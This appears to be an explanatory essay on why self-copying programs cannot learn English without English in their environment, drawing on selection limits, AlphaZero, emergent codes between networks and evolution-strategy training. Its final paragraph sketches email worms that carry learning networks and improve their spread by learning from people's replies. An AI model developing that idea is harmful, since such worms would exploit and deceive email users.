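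In some programming languages, even programs that only copy themselves are too unlikely to arise by chance. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction but can express any computation. The shortest replicator they managed to write in it was 60 bytes long, or 25 bytes in a modified version. When they put a replicator into the soup, its copies often took over, but no replicator arose from random programs in billions of executions. Copying can even be impossible in a system that can run any computation. In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) constructed such a system on a grid and proved that it can't sustain non-trivial self-replication.

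An adult English speaker has learned an estimated 12.5 million bits of information about the language. Finding all of it by chance would take an expected number of attempts that is about 3.8 million digits long. The lowest estimate, 794,318 bits, is still about 33,000 times the 24 bits needed for an Avida replicator, and each additional bit doubles the expected number of attempts. These estimates are rough, but no plausible correction would bring them close to 24 bits.

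A single program in the soup is also too small. It holds 64 bytes, or 512 bits, while matching just 100 words with 100 meanings takes 525 bits. The whole soup holds 67 million bits, enough for the 12.5 million bits, but it starts out filled with random bytes and later fills with copies of replicators.

### How fast selection could supply the information

Suppose instead that a test of English decided which programs survived in each generation. Selection would then supply information, but at a limited rate. In the simplest model, if half of the offspring survive, selection supplies at most one bit per generation, as much as the answer to a yes-or-no question. At that rate, 12.5 million bits would take at least 12.5 million generations.

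Larger broods raise the limit, but only slowly. *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of two parents with 16 children, where two survive to reproduce. Selection keeps one child in eight, which is 3 bits per generation, and the time falls to about 4.2 million generations. Finishing in 1,000 generations would require each survivor to be the best of 2<sup>12,500</sup> offspring.

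Recombination, the mixing of genes from two parents, can help much more. The physicist David MacKay analysed this in his 2003 textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*. In his model, a genome has *G* genes, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good genes. The fitter half of the children survive. With mutation alone, the population gains at most about one bit per generation. With recombination, it can gain on the order of √*G* bits, because children of the same parents differ by about that many good genes and selection can act on all of them at once. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* also credits MacKay with showing that recombination speeds up the gain of information. If each of the 12.5 million bits were a separate gene, √*G* would be about 3,500, so the task would take thousands of generations instead of millions.

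The computer scientist Chris Watkins also found that sexual evolution has a much higher capacity than asexual evolution. He writes in *Precision of adaptation* that using this capacity requires a genetic code that spreads information over many genes. Knowledge of English would have to be stored so that each gene contributed a little on its own, a condition that MacKay's model simply assumes.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit, which shows that one bit per generation isn't a universal ceiling. They measure information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of a population's possible states from what they would be without selection. The cost of selection is

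*C* = Σ<sub>*g*</sub> *x<sub>g</sub>* *w<sub>g</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *w<sub>g</sub>*,

where *x<sub>g</sub>* is the share of the population with genotype *g* and *w<sub>g</sub>* is that genotype's number of offspring relative to the average. If half the population has no offspring and the other half has twice the average, *C* is ½ × 2 × log<sub>2</sub> 2, or 1 bit. The most that a population of size *N* can then gain in one generation is *kNC* bits on average, where *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction in which selection acts on both parents.

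For a population as large as the BFF soup, the ceiling is therefore 131,072 bits per generation rather than one, and 12.5 million bits would need at least 95 generations. Real populations may fall far short of this ceiling, especially when selection is strong. Suppose one individual in a population of 100 has a useful gene, and only that individual reproduces. Its relative fitness is 100, so the cost is log<sub>2</sub> 100, or 6.6 bits. Without selection, the gene would have a 1% chance of eventually taking over, so raising that chance to 100% gains 6.6 bits of information. This is one bit of information per bit of cost, although the bound would allow 100. Hledík and colleagues explain that earlier researchers found much stricter limits because they studied deterministic cases like this one. Weak selection is more efficient and can gain up to *N* bits per bit of cost in a population of *N*.

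| Basis of the estimate | Bits per generation | Generations for 12.5 million bits |
|---|---|---|
| The improvement measured in Avida | 0.13 | 93 million |
| Half survive, simplest model | 1 | 12.5 million |
| Two of 16 children survive | 3 | 4.2 million |
| MacKay's model with recombination | About 3,500 | Thousands |
| General ceiling for 131,072 asexual programs, half of which reproduce | 131,072 | At least 95 |

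Mutation also keeps destroying information that selection has gained. For a simple gene with two forms, Hledík and colleagues found that strong selection can maintain only about ln 2/μ bits per bit of cost, where μ is the mutation rate. At 0.024%, the default rate in the BFF soup, this is about 2,900 bits. Weak selection again maintains more for each bit of cost. In one simulation with 40 individuals and 1,000 genes, it maintained 88 bits at a cost of about a thousandth of a bit per generation, with each gene contributing less than a tenth of a bit.

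The limit on speed is therefore a weaker argument than the proof that the programs contain no information about English. The limit depends on the population, the kind of reproduction and the strength of selection, and under favourable assumptions it is high enough for rapid learning. These rates also apply to learning English only if survival depends on English. In a soup that rewards only copying, selection at 131,072 bits per generation would still add information only about copying, and the programs would be the same if English words had different meanings.

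## Objections from self-play, invented languages and evolution

A program that evolves only by copying itself gains no information about English, since its bytes would be the same whatever English words meant. Several well-known results seem to count against this. A program mastered chess without seeing any human games, networks that had to cooperate invented languages, and an evolutionary method trained a language model. Evolution also produced people, who understand English.

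### Chess without human games

DeepMind's program AlphaZero began by playing random moves against itself. Its network gave each possible move a probability and estimated who would win, and a search used both to look ahead. Training then adjusted the network so that its probabilities better matched the moves chosen by the search and its estimates better matched the results of the games. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero started with no knowledge of the games except their rules. Within 24 hours it played chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) at a superhuman level and beat a world-champion program at each.

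The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, while AlphaZero's network has tens of millions of parameters. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ask where the information in the network came from. By the data processing inequality, computation can't add information, yet AlphaZero learned openings, tactics and the relative values of the pieces through computation alone. If this is possible, perhaps a self-copying program could also arrive at English through computation alone.

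Finzi and colleagues answer that classical information theory doesn't account for how much computation a task takes. With unlimited time, a short program could play perfectly by following every possible game to its end, so the rules already determine the best move in every position. No real computer has that much time, so it needs a large stock of shortcuts, such as knowing which positions tend to lead to a win.

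They introduced epiplexity to measure how much of this kind of structure there is in data. Among all programs *P* that can predict some data *X* within a time limit *T*, let *P*\* be the one with the smallest value of

|*P*| + E[log<sub>2</sub> 1/*P*(*X*)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using the program's predictions. The epiplexity of *X* is the length of *P*\*, and the second term for *P*\* measures the part of the data that still looks random. A series of coin flips has almost no epiplexity, because a long program predicts it no better than a short one. The series 010101... also has almost none, because a very short program predicts it perfectly.

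Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training networks. Their simplest method takes the network's loss on each new example during training, subtracts the loss the finished network would have had on it, and adds up the differences. If the losses on four successive examples were 10, 6, 4 and 3 bits, and the finished network's loss would have been 3 bits on each, the estimate is 7 + 3 + 1 + 0, or 11 bits. They also use a slower, more rigorous method, which typically gives estimates several times smaller but ranks data in much the same order.

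They tested the idea on rows of 64 cells, each of which is on or off. At every step, a cell's new state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, so eight bits are enough to write down any such rule. The networks had to predict the row after 48 steps.

| Rule | Behaviour | Structure learned | Apparent randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
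| 15 | Repetitive | Little | Little |
| 30 | Chaotic | Little | Very high |
| 54 | Complex but partly predictable | A lot | Moderate |

The networks kept improving on rule 54, whose patterns include shapes that move along the row and collide. A network that learns how these shapes behave can predict the row without calculating every step. In a 64-step version, Finzi and colleagues also let some networks write out intermediate states. Once the networks had enough computing power, writing out these states worked better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped abruptly. The networks had probably switched to applying the eight-bit rule itself. The structure they had learned before was real and useful, but it all followed from that rule.

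### What the rules of chess leave out

Epiplexity explains how AlphaZero could learn so much from just the rules of chess, and it doesn't conflict with the proof that a soup of self-copying programs has no information about English. A perfect reasoner who knew the rules would have no uncertainty about which chess moves are best. The same reasoner would know nothing about which of 1,000 possible meanings "dog" has, so would still have about 10 bits of uncertainty. Computation can remove uncertainty that comes from a lack of time to reason, but learning what "dog" means takes evidence.

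Even chess has conventions of the second kind. A program can discover through self-play that moving the pawn in front of the queen's bishop two squares is a good reply when White opens by moving the king's pawn two squares. But it could not learn from self-play that English speakers call this opening the Sicilian Defence.

Computation can also make hidden information usable. An encrypted English newspaper looks random to a computer without the key, but the encrypted bytes depend on the newspaper's text, so decrypting them makes it readable. The soup's starting bytes and rules, however, don't depend on English at all. The zero-information limit applies to the best possible guesser, so it also applies to every guesser with less computing power.

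Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a network learns, whatever the structure is about. They trained networks on records of chess games in two formats, with the final position either before or after the moves. Putting the position first is harder because the network has to work out how the game got there. This format had higher epiplexity, and networks trained on it later did better at judging which side was ahead, though no better at chess puzzles. What a network learns from one game may not transfer to another. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that an AlphaZero network trained on chess or shogi can't play Go well, even though networks of the same design learned all three games.

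A later program, MuZero, is consistent with the argument even though it doesn't need the rules to look ahead. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains that it learns them during self-play and plans with what it has learned. But MuZero makes its actual moves in an environment that follows the real rules, so the consequences of those moves are evidence about the rules, much as an English speaker's replies would be evidence about English. A soup of self-copying programs gets no such evidence about English because it contains no English speaker.

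One could also object that English itself follows from the laws of physics. Finzi and colleagues mention that with vastly more computing power, much simpler programs might model natural data by simulating the physical world. But the laws of physics are equally compatible with French, Koryak, and languages that nobody has spoken. To produce English in particular, a simulation would also need the right starting conditions and the right outcomes for any chance events. A description of those would already contain the information about English.

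### Codes that networks invent

AlphaZero plays against itself, but people use language to cooperate. Networks that have to cooperate develop their own signals, and some researchers had reported that these resembled human language. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, investigated when such a resemblance arises.

In their game, Task & Talk, an answerer sees an object that has one of four colours, one of four shapes and one of four styles, such as dotted or solid. A questioner can't see the object but has to name two of its properties, such as colour and shape, and only the questioner knows which two. The questioner sends a symbol, the answerer replies with a symbol, and they repeat this once before the questioner guesses. Both get a reward of 1 if the guess is right and −10 if either property is wrong. The symbols mean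 nothing at first. Training makes exchanges that lead to a reward more likely.

The networks always learned to play perfectly with the 80% of objects used for training. How they did with new objects depended on the symbols available.

| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Both properties right | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 12 | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 4, without memory | 74.4% | 94.9% |

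When the questioner and answerer had 64 symbols each, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used pairs of symbols as code names for whole objects. Both "14, 31" and "40, 1" meant a red, filled triangle. Objects outside the training set had no code names, so the questioner usually got at least one of their properties wrong.

Kottur and colleagues then allowed three symbols for questions, enough for one per property, and twelve for answers, enough for one per colour, shape and style. The networks didn't use the symbols that way. The questioner used its first symbol to indicate which two properties it needed, and the answerer used its two replies together to identify one of the 16 possible combinations, with the second reply having no meaning on its own.

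The code became compositional, with a separate meaning for each symbol, only after Kottur and colleagues cut the answerer's symbols to four and erased its memory between rounds. The questioner then used X to ask about colour, Y about shape and Z about style. If it asked Y and X about a red, filled square, the answerer replied 2 for "square" and 4 for "red". This code worked much better than the earlier ones on new objects, though the test included only about 13.

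These experiments support the idea that the right pressures can produce some of the structure of human language, but not that the result would be English. Even for a code as simple as the last one, there are 6 ways to assign three symbols to three properties and, for each property, 24 ways to assign four symbols to its four values. That gives 6 × 24 × 24 × 24, or 82,944, codes that would earn the same rewards. Accidents of training determined which one the networks used, and the game would have rewarded "red" no more than "4".

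### Cooperation without a shared language

Networks that communicate in an invented code may not even share that code. In *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019) gave each of two networks half of a picture. The networks exchanged messages and then had to choose which of ten captions described the whole picture.

Pairs of networks learned to do this well. But when Graesser and colleagues made a network play with a copy of itself, its success rate fell to 10%, the same as guessing. Each network had learned to understand its partner's signals but sent different signals itself. In groups of three to ten, the networks did as well with copies of themselves as with others, so each group had developed a common code.

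Graesser and colleagues also brought together groups that had developed separate codes. When they connected some members of two groups of ten, all the members gradually came to understand one another, including those that never interacted directly with the other group. When one group was larger, its code almost completely replaced the other. When the groups were the same size, they developed a new code that was simpler than either original. Human languages can change in similar ways when their speakers come into contact. A program would therefore have a reason to adopt English if it had to cooperate with a large community of English speakers, but not if it only dealt with other programs like itself.

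*Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) found that two partners can cooperate perfectly without interpreting their signals the same way. In its game, a sender sees the state of its environment and sends a signal to a receiver in a separate room, who chooses an action. Each state has one correct action, and both players learn whether the receiver chose it. The sender never sees the action, and the receiver never sees the state.

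A misunderstanding can go unnoticed. Suppose the receiver should pull the left lever when a lamp is red and the right lever when it is green. Ada sends "zub" for red and "mip" for green. When they swap roles, Bo sends "mip" for red and "zub" for green. The receiver always pulls the correct lever, although Ada would pull the wrong one if she heard her own signal. A third player, however, would find that "zub" means red when it comes from Ada and green when it comes from Bo.

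Kondylidis and colleagues found that partners with such mismatched codes failed to cooperate successfully with newcomers, even after thousands more games. Players reliably came to share interpretations only when there were at least three of them and each could interact with all the others. These were simple simulated players in an artificial game, but the result agrees with what Graesser and colleagues found in neural networks. It also means that a program could learn to cooperate successfully with a single English speaker through rewards alone without learning English.

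### Training a language model by evolution

An evolutionary method can also train a language model, as *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) showed with a system called EGGROLL. So the reason evolved programs don't understand English can't be that only gradient descent can produce a language model.

EGGROLL makes many slightly different copies of a model, measures the fitness of each and combines the changes, giving more weight to those that worked well. If *M* is a table of parameters, *E<sub>i</sub>* is the random change in copy *i*, *f* is fitness, *N* is the number of copies and σ and α set the sizes of the changes and of the update, then each round replaces *M* with

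*M* + (α/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *E<sub>i</sub>* *f*(*M* + σ*E<sub>i</sub>*).

The earlier example about "The keys to the cabinet" shows why this works. The model gave "are" a probability of 0.3, and calculating the gradient showed that raising its score would lower the loss at a rate of 0.7. Suppose one mutant's score for "are" is 0.1 higher and another's is 0.1 lower. Their losses, using natural logarithms, are 1.135 and 1.275. Dividing the difference in loss, 0.14, by the difference in score, 0.2, gives the same rate of 0.7 without calculus. In a real model, each mutation changes all the parameters at once, so estimating the rate for one parameter takes a great many copies to average out the effects of the others.

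Sarkar and colleagues proved that this average approaches the true gradient in very large models if the mutations are small enough. The change to each parameter must shrink faster than 1/√*d*, where *d* is the number of parameters, because many small changes add up to a large one. If each of a billion parameters changes by about 0.001, the model as a whole moves a distance of about 32. With larger mutations, the average can differ from the gradient or grow without limit.

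Storing a separate set of random changes for every copy would take too much memory, so EGGROLL builds each table of changes by multiplying two short lists of random numbers. A table with 256 rows and 256 columns takes 512 random numbers instead of 65,536. The changes in each copy are less varied, but the combined update does not have this limit.

They used EGGROLL to train a small recurrent network from scratch to predict text one character at a time, using the MiniPile corpus. With 1,048,576 copies per round, the network's loss on new text fell to 3.40 bits per byte. A transformer with the same number of layers and the same width, trained by ordinary gradient descent, reached 3.58. The evolved network needed about 180 times as many GPU-hours (hours of work by a graphics processor) as the transformer. With only two copies per round, it did much worse.

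The experiment shows that a model can begin to learn English through random changes and a measure of fitness, but neither model was close to understanding English. Both did slightly worse than Shannon's estimate for a predictor that uses only the preceding letter, though his text was simpler. The results are not a fair comparison of evolution and gradient descent, because the two networks had different designs and developers normally use more effective versions of gradient descent.

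The experiment scored each copy on how well it predicted the corpus, so every score carried information about English, which selection for copying alone does not provide. A separate program made the copies and combined the changes, so the experiment also didn't involve self-replicators. Self-copying programs therefore fail to learn English because they have no corpus, and lacking gradients only makes learning slower.

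### Human evolution

Human evolution is probably the most natural objection to the claim that copying can't lead to English, because in that case it apparently did. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for leaving descendants, and no ancestor from the Stone Age had ever heard English, yet people now understand it.

But evolution gave people a capacity to learn a language that, like training on brackets, supplies none of the words. Each child learns English from people who speak it. A baby whose biological parents speak English will grow up speaking French if a French-speaking family adopts her. Vocabulary also changes much faster than genes. A thousand years ago, English speakers usually called a dog a "hund", and their descendants needed no genetic change to say "dog".

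A broader version of the objection is that self-copying eventually produced English, along with creatures that understood it. The first living things did little more than copy themselves, and billions of years later their descendants were speaking English. But those descendants didn't have to match an existing standard, because English was whatever they came to say. Self-copying programs might also evolve a language after a very long time, and they would understand it as well as people understand English. But the chance that its words would have the same meanings as English words is negligible.

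Some linguists think that "evolution" describes the training of a language model better than "learning" does. *The Darwinian mind of the machine* (van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, 2026) argues that people confuse learning, maturation and evolution. Learning depends on experience. In maturation, experience only triggers the growth of an inborn ability, as Chomsky believes happens with grammar. Evolution works through variation and selection over generations. The paper classes the training of language models as evolution. In its analogy, the possible settings of the parameters are the population, each step of gradient descent is a small mutation, the corpus is the environment and the need to predict the next token is the selection pressure.

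They make this argument to defend Chomsky. If training resembles evolution, a language model's success isn't evidence about whether children need an inborn grammar, because the model may have evolved something similar during training. But the comparison is loose. Evolution varies many organisms blindly, while gradient descent usually changes a single model in a calculated direction. EGGROLL fits their description much better than ordinary training does. People are also born without any English vocabulary, whereas a model gets its general abilities and its vocabulary from the same text.

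Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro describe an environment that consists entirely of human language, in which a model "survives" only by predicting it. Whether or not one accepts this analogy, it helps show that a soup of self-copying programs lacks human language to predict. The environment there consists of other programs, and a program survives by getting itself copied.

### When a self-copying program could learn English

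None of this means that a self-copying program could never learn English. It could do so if three conditions held:

1. Its environment includes English text or people who speak English.
2. Programs that make use of this English leave more copies.
3. Variation and selection can lead from the existing programs to one that learns the language.

The first condition removes the assumption behind the zero-information proof. If the environment contains English, what happens to the programs can depend on what English words mean, even if the programs don't read anything themselves. If a person asked each program a question in English and deleted the ones that answered wrongly, the deletions would carry information about English too.

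Access is not enough without the second condition. If someone filled part of a soup with pages of an English novel, replicators would probably overwrite them, because a program gains nothing by leaving them intact. Even if a replicator copied a paragraph along with itself, it would not understand the paragraph. In Cicala and colleagues' experiment, programs evolved to solve polynomials because solving them increased their chances of interacting with other programs. Correctly predicting the next character of a novel could bring the same advantage.

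The third condition is harder to assess. The programs would need far more memory than they have in the original soup, and the early steps towards English would have to help them leave more copies. For example, a program that predicts spaces slightly better than chance would have to leave more copies than one that doesn't. None of the experiments described here has produced a self-copying program that learns English, so nobody knows how difficult this would be.

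Selection could store English in the inherited code a little at a time, but the limits on selection might make this very slow. A program that learns from text during its own lifetime, as children learn from speakers, would probably be easier for selection to find. Such a program could be much shorter than a description of English because it wouldn't have to contain any English words. It could gain information from every sentence it read, without waiting for the next generation.

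A computer worm that spreads by email already meets the first condition, because it copies itself among people who write in English. It could meet the second, because it would spread further if its messages made sense to them. The third condition is the obstacle, because random changes to a worm's code usually break it. But if worms carried a network that could learn from the replies they received, those that learned better would leave more copies, and people's emails would serve as their corpus.
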